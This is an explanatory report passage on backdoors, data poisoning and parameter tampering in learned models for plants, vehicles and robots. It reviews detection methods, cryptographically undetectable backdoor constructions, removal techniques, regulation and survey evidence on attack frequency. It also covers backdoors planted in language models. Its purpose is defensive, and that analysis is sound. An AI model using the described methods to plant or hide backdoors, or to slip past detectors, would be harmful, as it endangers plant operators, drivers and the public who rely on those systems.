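The positions of flipped bits can help distinguish faults from attacks. In the attacks that Li and colleagues studied, all 1,000 flips in one model and 913 of 1,000 in the other hit the highest bit of a weight. A random flip in an 8-bit weight has a one-in-eight chance of hitting that bit, so the chance that ten random flips would all hit it is about one in a billion. However, a single flip in the highest bit is weak evidence of an attack, and an attack that works with any bit, like the one by Abumandour and colleagues, would not leave this pattern. If thousands of parameters have changed slightly, the model is much more likely to have been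 retrained or replaced than altered by faulty memory.

Online retraining makes authorised changes harder to verify, because each round can change most of the parameters and require new hashes and checksums. If the retraining program approves its own results, an attacker who takes it over can approve any model. With weekly retraining, an engineer or a separate computer could test each new version before signing it.

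The first few seconds of the response are much the same whatever altered the parameters, because the process needs a working controller. SANAI applies the same repair to bit flips from ageing, radiation and attacks. But a repair that leaves no record could hide an intruder, who could then try again. If there is time, the device should save the altered parameters before overwriting them, so that investigators can compare them with the clean copy.

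## Detecting poisoned data and backdoored models

Checksums and signatures compare a model with an approved copy, so they can't detect corruption from poisoned data that occurred before engineers approved the model. The defender must then look for signs of corruption in the training data, the finished model or the inputs it receives during use. Many of the best-known tests were designed for image classifiers, and some depend on features that sensor data and control models lack.

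### Checking the training data

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it since. Like signed training records, they can't expose false readings from a compromised sensor. They may be most useful after an attack, because engineers who discover a compromised sensor can remove everything it reported and retrain on the rest.

Outlier tests look for records that differ from the others, but they can miss a false record that pulls the fitted model towards itself, as in the tank example. Zhao and colleagues describe poisoned examples designed to blend in with genuine data. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker changes the inputs but leaves every label correct, so an inspector who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

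It is harder to fool a comparison with something the attacker doesn't control. Water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level:

rise in level = (volume in − volume out) / area of the tank's base

If a tank's base is 2 square metres and the flow meters show 0.5 cubic metres entering and 0.3 leaving, the level should rise by 10 centimetres. If the level sensor shows a rise of 7 centimetres, at least one of the three instruments is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

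A second level sensor would also help against the slow poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied. In the toy version of that attack, each false reading was 0.2 above the detector's centre, and each retraining raised the centre by 0.1. Suppose an independent sensor still reports the true value of 0, and the operator allows the two sensors to differ by up to 0.35. The false readings reach 0.4 in the third round and fail the comparison, five rounds before the attacker would have finished. This limit does not come from the training data, so the poison cannot shift it.

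These checks fail if the attacker controls enough instruments to keep the false readings consistent. The operator also has to allow for wear and calibration errors, so small false readings can go undetected.

The spectral-signatures method, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, looks for poison in the way a model processes its training data:

1. The defender trains a model on the suspect data.
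2. The defender runs all the examples with one label through the model and records the activations, the numbers that one of its later layers produces.
3. A program subtracts the average activations and finds the direction in which the remaining values vary most.
4. It scores each example by the square of its distance from the average in that direction.
5. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again.

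The method assumes that the poison causes more variation than anything else in the data. Suppose the examples labelled as speed-limit signs include 950 genuine photographs and 50 of stop signs with stickers. One activation is 10 when there is a sticker and 0 otherwise. The poisoned share *p* is 0.05, so the variance of this activation is 100*p*(1 − *p*) = 4.75. If lighting and camera angle cause a variance of 1, the sticker causes the most variation. The poisoned photographs score about 90 and the genuine ones 0.25.

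With five poisoned photographs in 1,000, the variance due to the sticker falls to about 0.5. The program then identifies lighting or camera angle as the main direction, and the defender deletes unusual but genuine photographs. This is a serious weakness if a backdoor needs a nearly fixed number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, because more genuine data would then hide the poison from the test without stopping the backdoor from working.

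### Reconstructing the trigger

A company that buys a finished model often can't inspect the training data, but it may be able to search the model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is a well-known method for image classifiers. It assumes that a small patch is enough to make a backdoored model choose the attacker's target class, while forcing it to choose any other class takes a much larger change.

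The defender needs the model's parameters and some clean images. For each class, a program searches for a pattern and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

altered image = (1 − *m*) × original image + *m* × pattern

The program uses gradients to make the following sum as small as possible across the clean images:

error in producing the chosen class + *λ* × size of the mask

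The number *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The defender then compares the mask sizes across all classes. Suppose they are 95, 100, 105, 110 and 12 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard statistical correction, to get about 7.4. It flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median by more than twice this corrected distance. The last mask is 88 pixels smaller, almost 12 times the corrected distance, so the model looks backdoored.

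TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research body IARPA, tested triggers that could be missed by a search for a small patch that works on every image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes "Instagram" triggers that change the colour of the whole image, so there is no small patch to find. Other triggers worked only on one class of object or in one part of the image.

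Clean models can also fail the test. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Such flaws, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", were a persistent source of false alarms. An attacker could exploit one, so the alarm may be useful even when nobody has tampered with the model.

People can sometimes recognise a reconstructed trigger. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers from lists of eight options. With FEUD, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish and 85 per cent a fork. Only 3 per cent recognised an apple and 5 per cent an elephant-skin texture, both worse than guessing.

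### Learning to recognise backdoored models

TrojAI began in 2020 and ran a series of contests in detecting backdoors. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams submitted programs to identify the backdoored ones. Most programs either reconstructed triggers or analysed the models' weights.

Weight analysis starts with a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored. For each layer, a program calculates statistics such as the maximum, mean and spread of the weights. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups and applies it to the suspect model. An attacker could rearrange a network's neurons without changing its outputs, so the method's developers favoured statistics that do not depend on neuron order.

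Reese and colleagues report these results for one such method:

| Contest | ROC-AUC (higher is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

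ROC-AUC is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Cross-entropy also penalises confident mistakes. A program that answered "50 per cent" for every model would have a cross-entropy of 0.69. This method did barely better than that on object detection and worse in the third malware contest.

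Of the tasks in this list, object detection is the closest to what a car's camera system does. The reinforcement-learning agents were much simpler. They had to cross a small grid without stepping into lava, and the backdoor made them step into it. In the second contest, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which could also occur by chance. The high scores suggest that weight analysis can work well on small control models, but the teams had more than 200 example models to learn from in each contest.

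A plant's anomaly detector may be the only one of its kind. Engineers could train a few hundred small copies, poison half of them, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, but it would learn to recognise only the kinds of backdoor they had thought of. Reese and colleagues found that many detection programs were very sensitive to changes in the suspect model's training. Weight analysis also tended to work less well on larger models, where an attacker can spread the backdoor across many small changes. Trigger reconstruction was less affected by model size, but took much more computation.

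The programme also tested weaker backdoors, which respond to only some uses of the trigger. These could suit an attacker who can show the trigger to many cars and needs only a few to respond. On models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. On larger language models, four detectors had achieved perfect scores on strong backdoors, but in the worst case performance on weaker ones was roughly as poor as guessing. The test on larger language models included only 12 weakly backdoored models.

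### When few models are poisoned

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but an operator would expect a far smaller share. For a detector with the same error rates, a much larger proportion of alarms would therefore be false in operation.

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner detects 95 per cent of poisoned models but also flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Of the 5,090 flagged models, therefore, only 95, or about 1.9 per cent, are poisoned.

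| Share of models that are poisoned | Chance that a flagged model is poisoned |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% |

The scan is still informative. A flagged model is almost 19 times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random, and an unflagged model has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being poisoned, down from 1 in 1,000 before the scan. But an operator who discarded every flagged model would throw away more than 50 clean ones for each poisoned one.

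If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, the chance would rise to 27 per cent, and if a third did too, it would rise to 87 per cent. This assumes that the scanners make independent mistakes. If a clean model has a natural trojan, several scanners might flag it for the same reason, and their agreement would mean much less. A different kind of check, such as tracing the training data, would be better evidence.

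### Checking inputs during use

An operator who can't see the training data or the parameters can still watch how the model responds to live inputs. STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues published in 2019, tests each image before the system acts on it. It relies on the trigger being strong enough to override everything else in the image.

The program blends the incoming image with several clean ones and runs each blend through the model. It measures the model's uncertainty about each blend by its entropy:

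entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where each *p* is the probability the model gives to one class. An ordinary image usually becomes confusing when blended with another. If the model gives four classes a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. But if a trigger still dominates the blend, the model might give one class 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, for an entropy of only 0.24. The program averages the entropy over all the blends and raises an alarm if the average is unusually low.

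STRIP can fail if blending destroys the trigger. For example, a backdoor might respond to a sticker only when it is on a stop sign. Blending in another image could stop the model from recognising the sign, so the backdoor would not activate. The entropy would look normal, even though the original image would have fooled the model.

False alarms also add up quickly during use. If a vehicle checks ten clean images a second and 1 per cent of them raise an alarm, it will get 360 false alarms an hour. The vehicle can't brake for each one, so it would need to combine results from several frames or check them against another sensor.

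An operator who can see inside a model may learn more from its activations than from its outputs. TrojAI researchers averaged a language model's activations when its backdoor was active and when it was not, then used the difference between the averages to classify new inputs. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993 for the best layer in each case. But they had trained these classifiers on examples of the actual trigger. The activations therefore contain a strong signal, but the results don't show that a defender who doesn't know the trigger could find that signal.

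### Applying the tests to physical systems

Reese and colleagues found that a detection method developed for one type of AI often failed on another and took considerable effort to adapt. Some of the difficulties for industrial plants, vehicles and robots come directly from how the methods work.

Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures examine one class at a time. Autoencoders that reconstruct sensor readings and models that output a steering angle have no classes. A defender could search for the smallest change that makes a car turn sharply left, but would have to repeat the search for every other dangerous action.

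Triggers may also extend over time. In the driving attack by Chen and colleagues, the trigger was the movement of two other cars, so a search confined to single images would miss it. A search through sensor data has to cover many signals over many time steps. It also has to account for the limits of the physical process, or it may find "triggers" that could never occur, such as a water level that jumps by a metre between two readings.

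STRIP's blending has a similar problem. If a pump is on in one record and off in another, their average shows it half on. A detector trained only on pumps that are fully on or off might react to this impossible state whether or not a trigger is present. The spectral signatures method could delete the winter records, because the strongest variation in a year of plant data might come from the seasons.

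Even a successful reconstruction may be hard to interpret. Most people can recognise a picture of a fork, but it would take an engineer who knows the plant to judge whether a pattern across 30 sensor signals is suspicious.

TrojAI included one contest with a task like a mobile robot's. The organisers trained a simulated wheeled vehicle to reach a target and avoid an obstacle, using simplified lidar readings. When other objects moved into certain positions around the vehicle, for example on both sides, the backdoor made it head for the obstacle. The organisers built 240 models for this contest, but the weight-analysis results above cover only earlier models.

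In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors in perception, planning and action, so a robot that uses a separate model for each stage would need a scan of every model. They describe the safety problems specific to embodied AI as underexamined.

Some recent defences for physical systems do not try to identify poisoned data. One is the robust training that Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee tested on smart meters. Another is retraining on clean images, which only slightly weakened the backdoor in Liao and colleagues' lane model.

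### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker who trains a model for a customer can insert a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, and they gave two constructions for doing so.

The first uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks each input for a valid signature. With the secret key, the attacker can slightly alter an input so that it contains one, and the model then produces the attacker's chosen output. Anyone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that activates the backdoor. The proof therefore assumes that forging signatures is impractical, as does model signing.

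An inspector who could see the model's parameters might notice the component that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the parameters and the training data, but the proof covers only certain training methods. These methods transform the inputs using a large set of random numbers and then learn from the result. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is impractical to solve.

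Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in a classifier. Not every backdoor is hard to find, however, and TrojAI's programs detected many that attackers had planted by ordinary means.

Their attacker also has more control than someone who can only poison data. The second construction requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training, so a plant could prevent it by training its own model on a secure computer. The first construction would probably be difficult to activate through a camera, because noise would change some of the digits in the signature. An attacker who could send digital readings straight to the model would not have that problem.

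In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) examines attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attack works only if the model can learn a rule for recognising the trigger from those examples. In that case, a defender with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same training program and learn the rule too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule that depended on a secret key. With the easier kind, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together, but neither did better than chance with the harder kind.

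The defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which may be unavailable before an attack, so the result is most useful to investigators who have already recorded several triggered failures. It does not cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to the secret key, and it concerns reconstructing the trigger's rule rather than detecting or removing a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

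According to Reese and colleagues, later work by Goldwasser and others provides evidence that removing backdoors could avoid some of the difficulties of detecting them. One approach works when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a straight line.

Suppose the correct rule for the tank is *y* = 2*x*, but a backdoored model gives 1.75 instead of 4 when *x* is 2. The defender picks a random number *r* and subtracts the model's output for *r* from its output for 2 + *r*. If *r* is 5, this gives 14 − 10 = 4, the correct value. The defender never queries the model at 2, so the backdoor does not activate. Repeating this with several random numbers and taking the median protects against a query that happens to hit another corrupted value.

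The defender doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor, or even that the slope is 2. But the correct relationship must be close to a straight line or another suitable formula, and the model must be right for most inputs. Some relationships in a plant may fit such a formula, but none connects a photograph of a road to the position of its lanes.

More general methods retrain the model, remove suspicious neurons or train a new model to imitate the old one. TrojAI scored these methods by a measure called fidelity:

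fidelity = share of attack success removed × share of ordinary accuracy kept

If a method reduces the attack success rate from 100 to 40 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. In a published snapshot of the contest for language models, the best of seven entries scored 0.52. An entry with the same name as the organisers' example code came third with 0.45.

Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Treating a clean model usually reduces its accuracy for no benefit. For a small anomaly detector, discarding the model and training another may be simpler, provided the plant still has records from before the attack.

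## Whether ordinary security controls are enough

Ordinary security controls protect a stored model file well but are much less effective against false data from an approved source. Most of them check who sent something, who may change it and whether it has changed, but not whether a sensor reading is true or a supplier's model contains a backdoor. Reynolds and other engineers may therefore be right that established practice covers most of the risk from some attacks, but it covers little of the risk from others.

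### Controls for each route

| Route | Ordinary controls that help | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor readings | Locked cabinets, network zones | Plausible false readings from an approved sensor |
| Poisoned supplier data | Supplier checks, signed data | Data that was false before the supplier signed it |
| Backdoored pretrained model | Supplier checks, acceptance tests | A backdoor whose trigger the tests don't include |
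| Replaced model file | Access rights, signed updates, backups | A stolen signing key, or an intruder in the vendor's update system |
| Insider's change | Approval by a second person, logs | Changes the second person can't interpret |
| Memory fault | No untrusted programs on the device, error-correcting memory | Hardware shared with strangers, as in a cloud |

The engineers' argument that ordinary controls are enough is strongest when an attacker replaces the model file. A plant can stop or undo most such attacks by limiting write access, accepting only signed updates and keeping a clean copy offline, the same measures that protect an ordinary control program.

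Approval by a second person is less useful for a model than for a control program, because an engineer can read a program but not a million parameters. For a small model, the second engineer could rerun the training on the approved records and check that it produces the same parameters. This would expose a colleague who had overwritten a parameter, but not one who had falsified the records, because retraining on them would reproduce the corrupted model. A plant that retrains 20 models every week would also need 1,040 approvals a year, and people who approve that many changes may stop checking them closely.

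Backups can fail against slow poisoning. If an attack like those on the water-treatment detector took nine months of weekly retraining and the plant kept only the last 12 versions, all 12 would be poisoned by the end. An older version might be clean but no longer fit the process. The operator would then have to train a new model without the suspect sensor's records.

### False readings through an approved channel

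Suppose the tank's PLC is in one network zone and the historian is in another. The conduit between them lets the PLC send level readings to the historian and blocks everything else. A firewall enforces this by comparing each message's sender, recipient and type with a list of approved combinations.

If a compromised sensor reports a rise of 3 centimetres instead of 4, the PLC passes on the 3. The message has the correct sender, recipient and type, so the firewall lets it through. Encrypting or signing the message would not help, because the number was already wrong when the PLC sent it.

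A one-way connection doesn't stop data poisoning either. CISA recommends pushing data out of the control network to the AI system, so that an intruder in the AI system has no permanent path back into the plant. This protects the controllers well, but the link still carries poisoned readings to the AI system along with the genuine ones.

Kravchik and colleagues assumed that network separation worked, so their attacker could not enter the network behind the sensor. The attacker still poisoned the detector in most of the later tests.

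Separation made the attack harder by confining the attacker to one sensor. In a real plant, it might also stop an intruder from stealing a copy of the detector. That could matter a great deal, because poison computed for one type of detector failed in every test against another. This result gives some support for keeping the model's design secret, which is an ordinary security control, but the tests covered only one alternative design.

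The operator can catch the false reading only by comparing it with a second sensor or the flow meters. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other instruments and even their own senses. Many plants have the instruments for such checks, but process engineers usually look after them, so a review of network security alone could overlook them.

### What the official guidance recommends

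In their December 2025 guidance on operational technology, CISA and its partners mostly extend existing practice. They want operators to list their AI components, log the components' inputs and outputs, and test new systems away from the working plant. They also want contracts to require vendors to disclose any AI in their products, say where they host the models, and let operators switch AI features off.

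They also recommend asking vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so a list that met the minimum might not identify a model's training data.

Some of the advice limits the harm a corrupted model can do, however it was corrupted. CISA wants operators to limit how far AI can control equipment without human involvement, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. These measures follow long-standing safety practice, which supports the engineers' view. They help less when the corrupted model is an attack detector, because a poisoned detector raises no alarm and so gives the operator no reason to switch it off.

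In its guidance, CISA tells operators to include data poisoning in their threat models, but also to keep refining their AI models with new plant data to improve precision and reduce errors. Data from a compromised sensor could influence the model at each update, and CISA does not suggest how to balance the two aims.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and partners from three other countries, has more detailed advice on training data. Its main recommendations are:

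- Keep a signed record of every change to the data, in a form that allows additions but no deletions where practical.
- Have each person who revises the data sign the revision.
- Check the database's certificate before every training run, and stop to investigate if the check fails.
- Clean the data before any training that adjusts the parameters.
- Consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data.

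The first three controls would make it much harder to alter the historian's archive unnoticed. The last, the supplier's signed certificate, is only as reliable as the supplier's own checks, because a supplier who had missed a backdoor could sign it in good faith.

Supplier checks matter most for models that learn from public data. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the image there. The NSA and its partners say that about $1,000 often buys control of enough images for effective poisoning, and that $60 was enough for one collection. They recommend recording each image's hash when it is added to the list and checking the hash on download. This attack could affect a car's camera model or a robot model built on a public model, but a plant detector that learns only from its own sensors would not be exposed.

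One piece of advice from the NSA and other agencies does not fit the research well. They say that gradual changes in a model are more likely to be drift and abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. This may be a reasonable guide to most intrusions, but an operator who relied on it could mistake nine months of slow sensor poisoning for pump wear.

The agencies also recommend adding enough genuine data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. This works for the simple tank model, but Souly and colleagues later found that extra genuine text did little to stop a fixed number of poisoned documents from planting a backdoor in a language model. More data may therefore protect a model's general accuracy without removing a backdoor.

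The NIST (2025) taxonomy is mainly a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. It leaves attacks on the computers that run AI to traditional cybersecurity, so an operator who used it alone would miss many of the ways an intruder could reach a model file. It also describes many defences against attacks on learning as "empirical and limited in nature". Engineers adopt them because they appear to work, without proof that they will resist new attacks. Cryptographic signatures have a firmer mathematical basis, which is a good reason to use them wherever they apply.

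NIST also lists control of the source code as a separate attacker capability, including control of third-party libraries and the program that supplies random numbers for training. Ordinary software controls are well suited to this threat. One of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described depends on replacing those random numbers, and a plant that approved and signed its training code could block it.

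Some requirements of ISA/IEC 62443 apply to learned models, although the standard was not written with them in mind. Its 2013 part on system security requires a control system to be able to detect unauthorised changes to stored software and information, which would include a model file. The system must also validate the inputs it uses for control. A simple range check would reject the most extreme false readings in the water-treatment recordings, but it would accept any false reading within the normal range.

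The standards also define four security levels according to the attacker's skill, resources and motivation. Poisoning the simulated chemical plant would require specialist knowledge of industrial systems, which the standards associate with the top two levels. A plant designed for level 2 would meet the standard without being designed to stop an attacker with that knowledge. Reynolds's assurance that embedded AI poses little risk to a compliant plant therefore depends partly on the level the plant's owner has chosen.

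### What the law requires

These documents are advisory. CISA states that all actions under its guidance are voluntary, and its *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages infrastructure operators to review the NSA guide. On its website, NIST calls the taxonomy voluntary guidance. ISA/IEC 62443 is also voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, these systems must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", which the Act uses to mean manipulating pretrained components used in training. Overwriting the parameters of a finished model seems to fall under the general duty to resist interference.

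Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| System | How the requirements will apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Directly, through Annex III of the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
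| Safety component in a lift or pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | Directly, through Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in an industrial robot or other machinery | Through additions to the EU's machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in a car | Through later changes to vehicle law | "In due course" |

Many models in a plant will not count as safety components. The amendment excludes systems whose only purpose is to improve performance, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger people or property. A recital in the original Act also excludes critical infrastructure components intended solely for cybersecurity. An anomaly detector sold only to catch cyberattacks, like the ones Kravchik and colleagues poisoned, might therefore fall outside Article 15.

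Older systems are largely exempt too. If a supplier puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. The supplier can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties. Because industrial equipment lasts a long time, a detector installed in 2027 could still be exempt in 2040. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

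The law also partly supports the view that ordinary security is enough. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products, is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in the AI Act's Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This legal presumption saves manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it does not show that a product's defences would stop poisoning.

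UN Regulation No. 156 requires car manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of software updates, and the EU applies it to new vehicles. The regulation defines software to include digital data, so it should cover a driving model's parameters. Its companion, UN Regulation No. 155, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks from their suppliers. Together, the two regulations fairly directly address unauthorised replacement of a model file. A backdoored model from a supplier is harder to stop, because a manufacturer that didn't detect the backdoor would sign the update and send it to every car.

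### Evidence that the controls work

Neither CISA nor the NSA reports in these guides how many operators follow the advice or how many attacks it has prevented. The survey by Grosse and colleagues offers only indirect evidence of adoption. Most organisations surveyed kept outsiders away from their final training data, but the results do not show how many plant operators do so.

Counting incidents would be a slow way to measure the benefit of ordinary security controls. Suppose one plant in 1,000 suffers a successful attack on a model each year, and good controls halve that rate. Over a year, researchers should expect about one attack among 1,000 plants without the controls and 0.5 among 1,000 plants with them, too few to show a difference. They would need to follow about 45,000 plants in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit at the usual level of statistical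 significance.

Controlled tests could provide evidence of how well existing controls work before a real attack occurs. CISA recommends regular red teaming, in which an organisation's own testers play the attacker. The testers could send 100 plausible false readings through an approved sensor channel on a test copy of the plant's systems and count how many reach the training set. If 90 got through, the operator would know that the controls do little to stop false data entering this way.

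## How often these attacks happen

Nobody knows how often attackers corrupt the learned models in physical systems. In a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning, two reported data poisoning, and neither mentioned a plant, vehicle or robot. A search of six public databases in November 2023 found six confirmed attacks on AI systems, none of which involved a poisoned or altered model in a physical system. These low numbers could mean that attacks are rare, or that victims fail to notice or report them.

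### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Example | What it shows about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers poison the detector in a simulated chemical plant | Nothing, because the researchers chose to attack |
| Exposed weakness | A company trains its model on data that outsiders can change | How many opportunities attackers have |
| Practitioner's report | An engineer describes poisoning in a survey | That someone believes an attack took place |
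| Confirmed incident | Investigators trace a failure to a deliberate attack | That at least one attack took place |

Only practitioners' reports and confirmed incidents bear directly on frequency. A thousand successful experiments would not show that anyone had attacked a working plant.

Published accounts often mix experiments with real attacks. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) lists data poisoning among the three most common attacks "reported in practice". One of its examples is an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues in which poisoning 8 per cent of the training data led a model to recommend the wrong drug dose for half of the patients. No patient received those doses. Another example is a real attack on the chatbot Tay.

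Counts also depend on how an incident is defined. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and later revised) uses a standard definition of a security incident that includes events which only potentially endanger a system. It also counts attacks by an organisation's own testers. This makes sense for sharing lessons, but a total counted this way would overstate the number of malicious attacks.

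### What practitioners report

The most direct evidence comes from Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever encountered a "circumvention" of their AI systems, and 24 said yes. The researchers then sorted the descriptions these people gave:

| What the participant described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
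| Evasion | 3 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

One of the two poisoning reports mentioned only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled the work or sabotaged it, which harmed the models.

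If both reports are accurate, 1.4 per cent of the participants had encountered poisoning. With so few reports, chance could easily have produced a different figure, and a confidence interval shows by how much. The exact 95 per cent interval contains every true share *p* that is reasonably compatible with two reports among 139 people. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which two or fewer reports would have only a 2.5 per cent chance:

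(1 − *p*)¹³⁹ + 139*p*(1 − *p*)¹³⁸ + 9,591*p*²(1 − *p*)¹³⁷ = 0.025

The three terms are the chances of no reports, one report and two reports, and 9,591 is the number of ways to choose two people from 139. At *p* = 0.051 the terms are about 0.001, 0.005 and 0.019, which add up to 0.025. The lower limit, about 0.0018, is the value of *p* at which the chance of two or more reports is 2.5 per cent. The interval therefore runs from about 0.18 to 5.1 per cent, and its upper limit is almost 30 times the lower one.

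The estimated share depends as much on how the researchers classified the answers as on chance. Without the vague report, it falls to 0.7 per cent, with an interval from 0.02 to 3.9 per cent. If poisoning lay behind all nine unclassifiable answers, it would be 11 in 139, or 7.9 per cent. The specific report concerned people with authorised access to the data, so the survey contains at most one case of poisoning by an outside intruder.

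Two of the three evasion reports came closest to a physical system, describing image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning. But the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

### Why 1.4 per cent is not an attack rate

An attack rate for physical systems would need a count of attacks and a count of the systems at risk over a known period:

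rate = number of attacks / (number of systems × years observed)

The survey can't be used to calculate an annual attack rate, because that requires knowing how many systems were attacked and how many years all the systems ran in total. For example, if 1,000 plants each ran a learned detector for two years and four were attacked, the rate would be 4 / 2,000, or 0.2 per cent a year. The survey counted people instead of systems, and two colleagues could have reported the same attack. It also asked about anything a participant had ever encountered, so the answers cover an unknown number of years.

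The participants were not a random sample either. Grosse and colleagues recruited first from their own contacts and then by messaging members of online groups, including one for a software toolkit used to test models against attacks. They did not pay participants. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had no exposure to the subject or found it irrelevant to their field. Another declined for confidentiality reasons.

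Self-selection could bias the result in either direction. Suppose 1 per cent of practitioners have encountered poisoning. If they were three times as likely as others to answer, they would make up 2.9 per cent of the sample, or about four people in 139. If confidentiality made them only a third as likely to answer, they would make up 0.3 per cent, and the survey would probably contain none of them. The confidence interval does not reflect this bias because it is calculated as if everyone were equally likely to take part.

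The mix of industries is also a problem. The largest groups worked in healthcare (12.9 per cent) and IT security (10.8 per cent), followed by marketing, computer vision and finance. An attacker has very different opportunities in a marketing database than in a water plant, so an average across these industries would not apply to either. Many participants also had little for an attacker to target, since only about 50 of the 139 worked for organisations that had been running models in production for a year or more. The researchers counted another 35 as academics without industry experience, and acknowledge that including them may have lowered the number of reported attacks.

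### Exposure and concern

In their larger survey of 271 practitioners, which ran from April to July 2023, Grosse and colleagues concentrated on what outsiders could reach. The answers measure opportunity:

| Question | No access for outsiders | Public access |
|---|---|---|
| Final training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |

The remaining participants either restricted access to certain people, such as employees or clients, or did not answer. Public access to a model generally lets people copy or inspect it, so the 7.7 per cent is not an estimate of how many models an outsider could alter.

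Even among participants who kept their final training set closed, at least 42 per cent took some of the data from public sources, while 47.1 per cent used no public data. Ready-made third-party models are a more common potential route for attack, since only 24.3 per cent of all participants said they used none.

About 9 per cent of the sample, or roughly 25 people, worked for car makers or their suppliers. The researchers did not publish separate figures for this group, and it would be too small to give a reliable estimate of how often rare events happen.

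Evidence that organisations worry about poisoning is easier to find than evidence of actual attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack on a model would affect them most. Poisoning was the most common answer, with ten responses, followed by model theft with six, while four organisations chose backdoored models. Each organisation could choose only one attack, but the published answers add up to 29, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

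The question was about damage, and an organisation can fear an attack it has never suffered. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked so high partly because the chatbot Tay was so well known. Interviewees at one financial company named Tay when explaining their worries. In the same study, a security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" compared with deceptive emails and malware.

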